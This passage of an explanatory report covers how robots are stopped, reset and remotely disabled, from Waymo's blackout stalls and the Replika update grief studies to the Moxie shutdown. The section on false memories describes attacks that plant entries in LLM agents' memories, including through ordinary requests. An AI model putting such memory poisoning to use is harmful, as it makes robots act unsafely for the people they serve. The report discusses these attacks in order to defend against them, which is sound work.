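In its filing, Waymo counted 829 cars that were in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of about two per car. KQED and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, both reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 cars that people had to retrieve. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic signals.

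*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city says these figures are probably too low, because its staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. It documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car themselves, while Waymo knew of only two.

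Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending a service prevents new trips but does not clear the cars already stuck in traffic. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive the locations of stranded cars, one of which was blocking a fire truck. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking each other. Someone therefore has to decide which car moves first, and a system that handles each car's request separately is badly suited to that.

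Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests rather than to lost connections. But an earthquake could easily cause both a surge in requests and a loss of connections, and more operators would do little to help cars that could not reach them.

#### What Waymo changed

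Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo's Chinmay Jain, cars in such a region no longer need to ask remote staff about dark signals. Marking the region is a better remedy than hiring more operators because it removes the requests, but a mistaken message to the whole fleet would make every car less cautious at once.

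The city's emergency and fire departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices directly. KQED reports that at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not commit to this or say how many extra staff it had hired.

The changes address blackouts, but the cars have since stopped together for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around the city's fireworks. In November, several got stuck on flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Days later, the company agreed to pause before the next storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). A planned pause is the safest way to stop a fleet, because the cars can finish their trips and park first.

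In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman's demand seems more important, because backup remote operations still rely on a connection to the cars.

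An operator can also reduce the harm by stopping a fleet in stages. If a fault makes every robot dangerous, they should all stop immediately. For lesser faults, a hospital could first halt the robots in storerooms and let those in corridors and lifts move out of the way.

### Which command should prevail

These failures suggest an order of priority between commands.

| Command | What it overrides | What ends it |
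|---|---|---|
| Local physical stop | Every remote command and the robot's own software | A reset by hand at the robot, then a separate start command |
| Remote stop | Remote steering and the robot's current task | The same |
| Remote pause | The robot's current task | A command to resume, if no stop is in force |
| Steering and ordinary tasks | Nothing above them | A new command |

The local stop comes first because the person beside the robot can see who is about to get hurt, and it works without a network. It has to act through hardware so that no remote command can cancel it, which Makris reported was possible on Yarbo's mower. On a humanoid, pressing the button should start the controlled descent and the hardware timer together, so that no remote command can keep the robot powered for longer. Updates should not be able to change the timer either.

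A remote stop must not be able to restart anything. The simplest design gives the remote receiver a switch that can open the motor circuit but cannot close it. An intruder who takes over that channel can then halt the robot, which may be costly or even dangerous, but cannot drive it into anyone. A late or repeated stop command is also harmless, because it does nothing to a robot that has already stopped. The robot should handle the command in the same way regardless of who is entitled to send it.

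If a remote stop can only be reset by hand, someone has to visit each stopped robot. If every one of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco had needed a manual reset, the streets would have stayed blocked for much longer. A remote pause should therefore be a separate command, which an operator can use for congestion, storms or a confusing intersection and lift from a distance. The remote stop is for cases in which the robot itself may be dangerous, and someone ought to look at it before it moves again.

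People nearby may also need to move a robot that has stopped. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals on a Waymo car, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If remote staff cannot move the car, the company may release control to the firefighters. This procedure leaves the final decision with the company and fails when nobody answers. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) quotes a letter from the mayor saying that manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed" on 4 July. A robot heavy enough to block a doorway needs a local release that works without a connection, such as a key that frees its wheels or lets a trained person drive it slowly by hand.

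## Erasing or replacing a robot's memory and personality

Stopping a robot preserves its memories, but resetting it can erase them and leave it running. After a reset, a care robot may walk, talk and cook as well as before but have no record that the person it cooks for is allergic to nuts.

### How a robot remembers

Robots hold several kinds of memory, often in different places. A map records walls, furniture and forbidden rooms, and it usually stays on the robot so that the robot can navigate when the network fails. A user profile lists facts about a person, such as a name, an allergy or a bedtime. Learned preferences may be simple settings, like a walking speed, or changes to the policy's weights. Episodic memory stores past events, mostly as fragments of earlier conversations and tasks. Manufacturers can keep profiles, preferences and events on the robot, on a server or on both.

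The language models behind many talking robots retain nothing between conversations, so engineers have to add a memory. In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for Kim, a humanoid robot head in Stuttgart. Kim's software transcribes what people say to it and sends the text to an OpenAI model, which converts it into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a question about dinner can match an old remark about ramen even if they share no words.

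The software compares the new vector with those in its database and picks out three times as many memories as it needs. It then ranks them:

score = 50 × similarity + strength

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. Strength depends on how old a memory is, how often and how recently the system has retrieved it, and how emotional the speaker was:

strength = [3 × max(0, 1 − 0.1 × days since creation) + 2 × ln(1 + retrievals) + 1.5 × max(0, 1 − 0.05 × days since last retrieval)] × (1 + 0.5 × emotional intensity)

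A memory's credit for being new runs out after ten days and its credit for recent use after 20 days, but its credit for past retrievals never fades. The software adds the top-ranked memories to the language model's instructions, and the model writes Kim's reply.

Suppose a user mentioned a nut allergy in a neutral sentence a month ago, and the system retrieved that memory once, on the same day. Its strength is 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4. An excited remark about a restaurant, made yesterday and retrieved once today, has a strength of about 8.4 if its emotional intensity is 1. The remark will outrank the allergy unless the allergy's similarity to the question is at least 0.14 higher. Aschenbrenner and colleagues meant strength to act as a tie-breaker, and this ranking is harmless for small talk, but a robot that prepares food should keep allergies in a profile that it checks before every meal.

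Kim's database is local, but its software relies on two OpenAI models that it reaches over the internet: the language model and the model that converts text into vectors. If OpenAI retired the vector model, Kim would still have its memories but could not search them until its operators converted every stored text again with another model, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

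To test what memory adds, the team asked people for six personal details, such as their favourite comfort food, and put the answers into Kim's database. A week later, 43 of them watched two videos, one of Kim with these memories and one without. On a seven-point scale, they rated Kim's sociability at an average of 4.40 with memory and 3.77 without, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Ratings of trustworthiness rose the most, from 3.21 to 4.09, and viewers found Kim no more disturbing with memory. But only 27 of the 43 preferred that version, a majority small enough to be due to chance. The viewers were mostly students, and none had got to know Kim and then lost it, so the study did not measure how being forgotten by a robot affects people.

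### Four operations called a reset

People use the word "reset" for four operations that leave different things intact.

| Operation | What survives | What changes or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping memories | The AI model, instructions, voice and general skills | Events and profiles, and sometimes maps and learned preferences |
| Changing instructions | Memories and the AI model | The robot's manner, priorities and refusals |
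| Swapping the model | Stored memories and written instructions | How the robot interprets both, and anything it had learned in the old weights |
| Restoring a backup | Whatever the backup contains, as it was on that date | Later changes to the parts that the backup covers |

Kim's instructions describe an ironic, friendly android. If its operators replaced that description with a formal one, Kim could still suggest ramen to the right person, but its tone would change. If they wiped the database instead, Kim would keep its ironic tone but lose its records of people.

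A new model can change a personality even when the memories and instructions stay the same. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the chatbot company Character.AI introduced a new model, users complained that its characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. Smaller changes may go unnoticed. Ashok and colleagues asked 27 specialists in human-robot interaction about robot personas, and the specialists doubted that users reliably notice subtle signs of a robot's personality. They also thought that a lasting persona needs memory as well as well-written instructions.

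A robot can also seem to have lost its memory when nobody has erased anything. The researchers produced a Kim without memory by stopping its memory program. Kim's software waited five seconds for the program to respond, then had the language model reply to the current sentence alone. An owner could not tell from the conversation whether the manufacturer had deleted the memories or only disconnected them, though only disconnected memories would be easy to restore.

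### How people react when a companion changes

The best evidence comes from chatbots. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of risks to minors. Replika's developer, Luka, responded by removing erotic role play for users worldwide, without warning. The chatbots still existed but now turned down advances with "let's change the subject". Of the four operations, this was closest to a change of instructions.

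*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 after it. Because the total number of posts also quadrupled, the share of negative posts is a fairer measure. It rose by about 11 percentage points. The change was much larger than over the same weeks of 2022 (d = 1.84) or around another Replika update (d = 1.87), so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain it.

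The number of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and their share of all posts rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. The software that sorted posts by emotion was imprecise. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled as sad and found explicit sadness in 65. In 40 of the 100, the user linked that sadness to the loss of their Replika.

The team also surveyed 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit, who rated their relationship with the chatbot as closer than the one with a close friend, but not as close as the one with a close family member. In another survey, 120 users imagined losing various things forever and rated how much they expected to mourn each one. Replika scored 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

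Two experiments, with 320 and 302 users of companion apps, then tested what kind of change causes the feeling of loss. Participants imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn the original companion.

| Imagined update | Mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| No change | 8.5 |
| No change, with an option to go back | 16.2 |
| The companion becomes cold | 50.6 |
| The companion becomes cold, with an option to go back | 39.0 |
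| *Second experiment* | |
| No change | 13.9 |
| The companion understands language better | 21.4 |
| The companion can talk with thousands of users at once and love hundreds of them | 40.0 |

The option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning after a bad change (d = 0.44) but did not eliminate it. It slightly increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. In the second experiment, participants agreed that both updates made the companion more capable, but both updates increased mourning. The effect was small for better language (d = 0.36) and large when the improvement made the relationship less exclusive (d = 1.01). A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that users will welcome an update because it scores better on tests. But participants only imagined these updates, and people often misjudge how they will feel. Luka let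 existing users return to the earlier version in March 2023, but the experiment is better evidence that this option helps because it compared people with and without it.

An enlarged version of the research, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, covers 54,861 posts and adds a second case, OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Negative posts on the Replika forums stayed above their earlier level on 29 of the next 30 days, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* gives effect sizes for sadness of d = 2.67 for Replika and 1.41 for ChatGPT. These describe how far the forums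 shifted, not how severely any one person grieved. The published 25-point rise for Replika is more than twice the 11 points in the earlier analysis, which sorted the posts with different software, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that he expects average users to react in the same way but less strongly.

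#### Thirty disruptions compared

Do and colleagues looked for patterns across 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new models, tighter content rules and limits on use. One was a partial loss of memory: the app Chai experimented with showing users only the last 14 days of their conversations. Users objected, saying they returned to older conversations to continue them.

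For 19 of the disruptions, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after each one. They used control forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for unrelated trends. After a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose immediately by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. The increase in stress then faded slowly.

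The kind of disruption mattered more than these averages suggest. When a change removed something users relied on to maintain the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46% compared with other disruptions. When the company offered no practical help, such as an export of conversations or continued access to the old version, the odds of loneliness rose by a further 49%. Companies offered such help in only 8 of the 30 cases.

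These estimates have wide margins of error because they are based on 19 events. The researchers also included most changes only if users had visibly complained, so the averages probably overstate the effect of an ordinary update. The lesson is still useful because a manufacturer can judge before an update whether it will remove something people depend on, and can prepare an export or a way to reverse the update.

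### How far the findings apply to robots

Only one of the 19 platforms was a robot, the children's companion Moxie, and the Replika and ChatGPT studies did not involve robots. Many robots now run on the same kind of language model as those chatbots, so an update can change their manner in the same way. Some owners will probably feel a loss, though how many, and how strongly, is unknown. Few people would mourn the loss of a warehouse arm, and people who buy a robot to clean floors are not looking for companionship, unlike Replika's users.

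A robot also keeps its body when its software changes, which may affect whether people still see it as the same robot. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) proposes that people recognise a particular robot by its body, voice and movements, its usual behaviour, and the history they share with it. Under this theory, some features matter more than others, depending on the relationship. A person might not mind a new shell but be upset if the robot stopped using a greeting they had worked out together.

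A familiar voice and body might therefore compensate for a small change in manner. If the manner, voice and movements all changed at once, the owner might feel that the robot had been replaced. Ru also expects many small updates to add up to a loss even when each is acceptable, and expects people to accept a change more easily if they helped choose it.

Ru ran no new experiment and presents these ideas as predictions. The closest robot evidence Ru cites is a short 2013 experiment in which an artificial character moved between bodies. The character's memory of earlier interactions affected how competent people thought it was, but did not convince them that it was the same character. Saving a robot's memories may therefore not preserve the robot its owner knew, although the experiment was too short to test the effect of years of shared memories.

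Ru's theory applies to memory compression, in which software replaces detailed records with summaries to save space. A summary such as "the user likes to be comforted" keeps the useful fact but discards the events that gave it meaning. A manufacturer could compress a robot's memory in a routine update without anyone thinking of it as a reset.

### Lost safety knowledge

When Kim had no access to its memory, it suggested pizza to everyone without reporting a fault. For most people, pizza is just a worse suggestion than their favourite dish, but it could be dangerous for someone with a severe milk allergy, and the fluent answer gives no hint that anything is missing. A safer robot would tell the user that it could not reach their records and refuse to prepare food until somebody had confirmed the allergies again.

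A reset can also erase the robot's routines and its list of forbidden rooms. The robot can map the walls again with its sensors, but no sensor can detect that the owner has forbidden it to enter the baby's room. If it restarts with permission to go everywhere, the reset has removed a safety limit. It should instead restart with every room forbidden and let the owner allow them one at a time. This takes the owner perhaps half an hour, which is reasonable after a rare reset but would be intolerable after every monthly update.

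Restoring a backup can mislead people more than a complete wipe, because the robot appears to have kept its memory. Suppose the latest backup is three weeks old and a doctor changed a patient's diet last week. The restored robot will recognise the patient and use the right name, but it will serve food from the old diet. Before the robot resumes work, it should show a person the backup's date and safety rules.

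### False memories

An intruder can also add memories. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* points out that a false entry might misstate a user's preference, the location of an object or a safety rule. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, warns that such an entry can make a robot repeat an unsafe action. The false memory can influence every later decision for which the robot retrieves it.

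The measurements come from software agents rather than robots. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), attacks on the memories of two agents succeeded about half the time on average. The agents retrieved stored entries without checking their source, and existing defences against malicious text gave only partial protection. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time after altering less than 0.1% of the stored data, which would be fewer than five memories in a robot with 5,000. The survey also cites an attack that planted memories by sending an agent ordinary requests, which suggests a visitor might be able to do the same by talking to a robot.

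In a system like Kim's, each retrieval would also strengthen the false memory, since the credit for past retrievals never fades. Recording who supplied each memory would help, because the robot could then accept changes to safety rules only from certain people. But anyone with root access, whether the manufacturer or an intruder, could forge that record too.

Restoring a backup can bring back a false memory. If an intruder planted the memory on 1 March and the manufacturer restores a copy made on 10 March, the robot will appear clean but still have the false memory.

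### Destroyed evidence

A robot's memory may be the best record of an accident. Suppose a robot serves nuts to someone with an allergy. The allergy may have been missing from the robot's memory, the system may have ranked it too low to retrieve, or the model may have received it and failed to use it. The fault could lie with whoever wiped the memory in the first case, whoever designed the ranking in the second, or whoever supplied the model in the third. After a reset, investigators may be unable to determine which of these happened.

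Even questioning the robot can alter the evidence. Kim's system ranks memories using the number of times each was retrieved and the date of the last retrieval, so asking Kim about an accident would change the ranking that investigators wanted to examine. They should copy the whole memory store before anyone speaks to the robot.

After an accident, the manufacturer has a conflict of interest because it may be liable and can also remotely erase the robot's record of what happened. Evidence could also be lost without any dishonesty, for example if an automatic update compresses old memories. To protect the record, the robot could make a sealed copy before any reset and send the copy's hash, but not its contents, to someone outside the company, who could later use the hash to check whether the copy had been changed.

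### When a reset is the right choice

Some resets protect people's privacy. A household that sells its robot will want to remove its conversations, camera images and floor plans, and a hospital should remove one patient's details before the robot moves to the next patient. *Safety in Embodied AI* notes that attackers can extract private data from stored memories, so deleting what the robot no longer needs leaves less to steal. Manufacturers may not have planned for these deletions. Only 20% of the robot instructions that Ashok and colleagues reviewed mentioned privacy, although several of the systems stored conversations or lasting user profiles.

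A thorough deletion has to cover summaries, vectors and backups as well as the original text, including any copies on other companies' servers. Wiping Kim's local database would not delete any copies that OpenAI had kept of the text it converted.

A reset is also a sensible response to an intrusion if the manufacturer repairs the software first. The backdoor in Yarbo's mowers survived a factory reset, so wiping one would have erased the owner's settings without removing the backdoor. Once the software is repaired, technicians can restore a backup from before the intrusion if they know when it began. Otherwise, they may have to wipe everything and ask the owner to enter the safety rules again.

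Deleting a robot's memory protects privacy but can also remove information needed for safety and accident investigations. Storing different kinds of data separately would ease this conflict. A short list of safety information, such as allergies and forbidden rooms, could survive an ordinary reset, and the owner could read it and transfer it to a new robot. The owner could wipe personal memories at any time. A sealed event log could delete itself after a fixed period unless someone reported an accident. Because the safety list would contain private medical facts, an owner who sold the robot would need a way to erase that list too.

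### Whether a reset could wrong the robot

People can grieve for an AI without believing that it has feelings. When the chatbot service Soulmate closed, users told the researcher Jaime Banks that they knew their companions were not real people but that their feelings about the connection were real, according to Scientific American. Their grief is evidence that the closure harmed them, but it does not show whether anything that matters morally happened to the chatbot, a question Ru's theory also sets aside.

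The strongest argument that a reset could wrong a robot comes from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They argue that two beings deserve different moral treatment only if there is a relevant difference between them. An AI could in principle share every relevant psychological and social feature of a human, and being made of silicon would not by itself be a relevant difference. If such an AI controlled a robot, erasing the AI's memories and character without its consent would be a serious wrong, much like doing the same to a person.

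The best-known reply is computer scientist Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argues that because people design robots, own them and choose their goals, they can also choose not to build robots they would owe anything. She also argues that treating robots as persons diverts concern and resources from human beings. If concern for a hijacked robot made its owner hesitate to wipe it, the delay would put people nearby at risk.

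The two arguments are partly compatible, because Schwitzgebel and Garza describe what people would owe to a machine with interests if one existed, while Bryson argues against building one. Her argument is the better guide for present robots, because nobody has shown that any of them has experiences that a reset could end. A robot's plea to be spared is weak evidence, since one line in its instructions could produce the plea and another could remove it. But Bryson's argument depends on designers being able to tell which machines have interests, and there is no agreed test. If they build such a machine by mistake, an encrypted backup would at least make a reset reversible, though it would also preserve private data that the owner may have wanted to erase.

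## Remote disabling and withdrawal of service by the manufacturer

A robot can be useless even when its body, software and memories are intact, if it needs authorization from a server to start or a connection to one to do its job. The manufacturer can cause this without breaking into the robot, and sometimes does so by going out of business.

### Three ways to disable a working robot

An explicit disabling command lasts longer than an ordinary remote stop. In a simple design, the server sends a signed message and the robot writes a flag to its permanent storage. Each time the robot starts after that, the startup program finds the flag and leaves the motors off. The robot stays disabled until the manufacturer sends a second message that removes the flag or someone with root access removes it by hand.

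A robot with a licence check must regularly receive a new signed permit from a server to keep working. Each permit has an expiry date, which the robot compares with its clock. Once the permit runs out, the robot limits its functions or does not start. A licence check can disable a robot unintentionally if the server fails, because the permit then goes unrenewed, just as it would after an unpaid bill. An activation check is similar but takes place when an owner sets up the robot.

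The harm from a failed server depends on when robots renew their permits. Suppose a permit lasts 30 days. If each robot waits until the last day to renew, and the renewal dates are evenly spread, about one robot in 30 will stop on each day after the server fails. If they all renew every night, each has about 29 days left, which gives the manufacturer time to repair the server. The drawback of a 30-day permit is that a stolen robot also keeps working for up to 30 days.

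A manufacturer can disable a robot by closing the server it relies on, which requires neither a command nor a check. The robot's requests then go unanswered. TRT World's *When a robot dies, are you sad?* reports that this happened to Jibo, a talking home robot, which told its owners about the shutdown itself.

### Moxie and the home server that replaced its cloud

Moxie was a small talking robot for children, made by the American company Embodied. At its launch in 2020, it cost $1,500, including a year of content, and $60 a month after that. Ackerman reported in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* that, according to Embodied, 90% of the processing took place on the robot.

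Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* reports that by 2024 Moxie cost $799 and could hold open-ended conversations, which required a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* explains that OpenAI's model supplied answers, which Embodied filtered before the robot spoke them. The filtering also ran in the cloud. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* says a program called KidFilter checked whether each conversation stayed on topics suitable for children. A robot can depend completely on remote processing even if it does most of its processing itself.

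In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing. Its *Closing FAQs* explained that the lead investor in a critical funding round had withdrawn at the last minute and that the company had found no replacement. The company said its robot Moxie would probably stop working within days, but it could not give a date. It offered no refunds, though it hoped to give priority to purchases from the previous 30 days if someone bought the company. Customers who had bought their robot on credit had to take up the remaining payments with the lender. Embodied's terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice.

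Many children were distressed, and one parent quoted in Longreads' *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (2026) hoped for "a couple days to say goodbye". The servers ran for several more weeks, but families could not have planned on that.

Embodied had also said in its closing notice that Moxie's cloud services "cannot be replicated locally". Former members of its technical team then built OpenMoxie, a program that runs on an owner's computer and replaces Embodied's servers. OSnews quotes the company's letter announcing the work and reports that the company planned to publish the source code. Inc. Russia credits the project to Embodied's chief technology officer, Justin Beghtol. A manufacturer's statement that its robot cannot work without its cloud may therefore mean only that nobody has built an alternative yet.

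OpenMoxie worked only on robots that had received one last update, version 24.10.803. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install it before the servers closed, which would happen by 30 January 2025 at the latest. Moxie was designed to contact Embodied's servers and needed new software before it could use an owner's computer instead. Embodied was the only practical source of that software, so the rescue depended on the company's update channel. A Moxie left unused through January missed the update, as did any robot whose owner had blocked updates to keep the manufacturer out. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* notes that many owners may have missed the update or been unable to complete the set-up.

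Embodied offered no support or security fixes for OpenMoxie and did not promise that it met consumer protection rules. Parents who installed it became responsible for running a server and for making sure that what the robot told their child was suitable.

In 2025, Moxie Robots, a separate company that had acquired the rights to Moxie, brought the robot back to the market. It required an activation code and charged $39 a month. The robots again needed an internet connection. They no longer had their stored memories of the children, because the new company had not received Embodied's customer data. Moxie Robots estimated that about 5% of existing robots had missed a critical update in 2022 and could not be paired with its service. Their owners could open the robot and load new software by hand, or buy another one for $499.

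Inc. Russia reports that the new company later announced that it was also closing, and told customers to delete their data and switch to OpenMoxie, the home server that Embodied's former staff had built. If so, families who had paid for a second service ended up with that server.

### Robots and machines that someone disabled on purpose

Embodied wanted its robots to keep working, but in other cases somebody seems to have wanted a machine to stop, for reasons ranging from theft to a dispute over repairs.

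In spring 2022, Russian troops took about 30 farm machines, including combine harvesters and seeders, from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in Ukraine. In a CNN report carried by CTV News, a local businessman said that the machines had travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya and that the thieves could not use them because of a remote lock. Accounts differ on who disabled the machines. The Washington Times (2022) reports that the dealership powered them down. DW cites a statement from the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose equipment was also stolen, that the machines were remotely locked. Both accounts could be true, since the machines came from more than one manufacturer, and whoever set the locks could presumably have lifted them.

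In February 2021, the art group MSCHF strapped a paintball gun to Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, and let people fire it from their phones. Boston Dynamics condemned any portrayal of its technology that promotes violence or harm, according to The Art Newspaper's *Artist collective strap paintball gun to robot dog to warn public*. The company's objection is well documented, but there is no good confirmation that it disabled the robot.

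Under the December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, a customer who uses the robot Spot as a weapon loses the software licence immediately, and the company may disable some or all of the robot's functions. The same clause applies to illegal use, to unstructured use in a home, and to a university that buys Spot at an academic discount and then uses it for other work. The clause gives no procedure for restoring the licence, so that decision would be up to the company.

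The evidence on the iLife A11 robot vacuum comes from one owner, the engineer Harishankar Narayanan. In a 2025 blog post, he wrote that the vacuum stopped working a few days after he blocked it from sending reports to its manufacturer's servers. When he took it apart, he found a changed startup script and a log entry that he read as a remote disabling command. He undid the change and the vacuum worked again. This is fairly good evidence that the changed script had kept the vacuum from starting, but weaker evidence of a deliberate punishment, because an automatic process might have made the change when the reports stopped.

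Narayanan's vacuum supposedly stopped because of a message from outside, but trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag may have locked without one. In 2022, several Newag trains would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. SPS hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector to examine the software on the trains' computers. At a hacker conference in December 2023, the researchers reported finding code that locked a train if it had stood for a time at the GPS coordinates of certain workshops, including those of Newag's competitors. They also found an undocumented sequence of cab controls that released the lock.

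If the researchers are right, whoever wrote the code controlled whether the trains ran, and a visit to a rival's workshop triggered the locks. Newag denies that it put such locks in its trains. It sued SPS and the researchers, alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition, and the litigation was still under way in December 2024. The researchers' evidence that the locks existed is strong because they were able to get trains running again, but a technical examination may not settle who wrote the code or why.

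### Theft, misuse and the seller's reading of the contract

A remote lock makes a stolen robot less valuable. If a thief expects the lock to work with probability q, the robot's expected value to the thief is

(1 − q) × price of a working robot + q × price of its parts

A lock that works 90% of the time cuts the expected value of a stolen $20,000 robot to $3,800 if its parts are worth $2,000. The lock deters only thieves who know about it. In Melitopol, locking the machines made them useless to the people who had taken them but did not prevent the theft.

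Disabling can also prevent injuries. If someone mounts a real gun on a robot, a court order may come too late, and the manufacturer may be the only party able to act within minutes. This is the best argument for letting a manufacturer disable a robot against its owner's wishes. But this argument applies only to urgent danger, and Boston Dynamics' clause goes much further. For example, a university that uses a discounted Spot for commercial work may owe the company money, but a court can decide the amount without anyone being in danger in the meantime.

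A disabling command lets a seller who believes that a customer has broken the contract act first, instead of having to go to court and prove it. The customer then has to sue to get the robot working again. A Spot customer would have to sue in the courts of Suffolk County, Massachusetts, without a jury. The terms exclude compensation for indirect losses such as lost production, except for breaches of the software licence section, so a customer whom the company had wrongly cut off might still have a claim. Many customers would find it cheaper to give in than to sue, even if they had kept to the contract.

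Automatic enforcement would make wrongful disabling more common. Suppose that 10 robots in a fleet of 10,000 are being misused by their owners, and that detection software catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. The system would disable nine misused robots and about 50 that were not being misused. Because misuse is rare, a person would need to review the decisions of even a much more accurate detector.

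A theft lock avoids most of these problems if the owner controls it. The owner knows whether the robot is missing, has little reason to disable it wrongly and can switch it back on. The manufacturer may still have to relay the command, but does not have to judge anyone's conduct.

### How well the proposed remedies would work

| Remedy | If the manufacturer goes bankrupt | If the manufacturer disables a robot in a dispute |
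|---|---|---|
| Deposited source code | Useful if the robot can switch to another server | Little help, because the code stays locked away while the company is in business |
| Guaranteed offline mode | Keeps the basic functions | Limits what the manufacturer can take away |
| Notice and appeal | Notice gives owners time to prepare; an appeal is useless | The most direct protection |
| Minimum support period | Works only if someone has set money aside | Helps if the promise also bars disabling without good cause |

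#### Deposited source code

A manufacturer can deposit its server code with an independent agent, who releases it if the company fails, but the code is not enough by itself. For Embodied's Moxie robots, the deposit would also have needed to include the signed update that let them connect to a different server. Without that update, the robots would not have connected to an owner's copy of Embodied's server.

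Releasing the company's signing key would solve this, but it would also let strangers install software on every robot. It is safer to design the robot from the start so that its owner can change which server it uses. The robot could require the owner to hold down a button on its body while making the change, which would keep intruders from doing it remotely. Owners would then not depend on a final update from a company that was running out of money and staff.

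The agent should also test the deposit, for example by building a server from it once a year and connecting a shop-bought robot to that server. Some parts can't go into a deposit. Embodied did not own OpenAI's language model, so the most it could have deposited was software that let owners choose a different model. A home server that sends conversations to a commercial model still depends on that model's owner.

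#### A guaranteed offline mode

In 2024, several groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the repair company iFixit, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to act on products that rely on outside software. They wanted companies to guarantee minimum support times and ensure that core functions would work offline. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* argues, however, that offline operation would be hard or impossible for AI devices like Moxie.

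The objection holds for open-ended conversation with a large model, but a robot can do useful things without one. Moxie's original activities included breathing exercises and drawing, and recorded versions could have run on the robot. Vacuums and mowers need a server even less for their basic work. A manufacturer could list the functions that will always work offline, and a testing laboratory could check the list by disconnecting the robot for longer than its longest permit.

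An offline mode weakens protection against theft, since a thief can keep the robot disconnected. Requiring the owner to enter a code at the robot after it has been switched off would restore much of that protection without a server. The owner would need a way to recover a forgotten code, and that process would also need protection against thieves.

#### Notice and appeal

In an ordinary contract dispute, the manufacturer could give 30 days' written notice identifying the alleged breach, and leave the robot working while an outside arbitrator considered the customer's reply. If someone was in immediate danger, it could disable the robot first but would have to justify the decision to the arbitrator within a few days. Disabling should never erase the robot's data, because a successful appeal could not restore it.

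A firm closing date would also have helped Moxie's owners, even though an appeal could not have saved the company. They could have installed the last update, looked for help with the home server and prepared their children.

#### Minimum support periods

Any support period set by law or contract should run from the last sale of a model. Moxie had been on the market for about four years when Embodied announced it was closing, but a family that had bought one for the holidays got only a few weeks of service.

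A promise of support does little for customers if the company cannot afford to keep it. Popular Science reports that when Amazon ended service for a version of its Astro patrol robot in 2024, it refunded the $2,349.99 price and added a $300 credit. Embodied had no money for refunds. To prepare for that situation, a small manufacturer could pay part of each sale into a separate fund that its creditors cannot touch.

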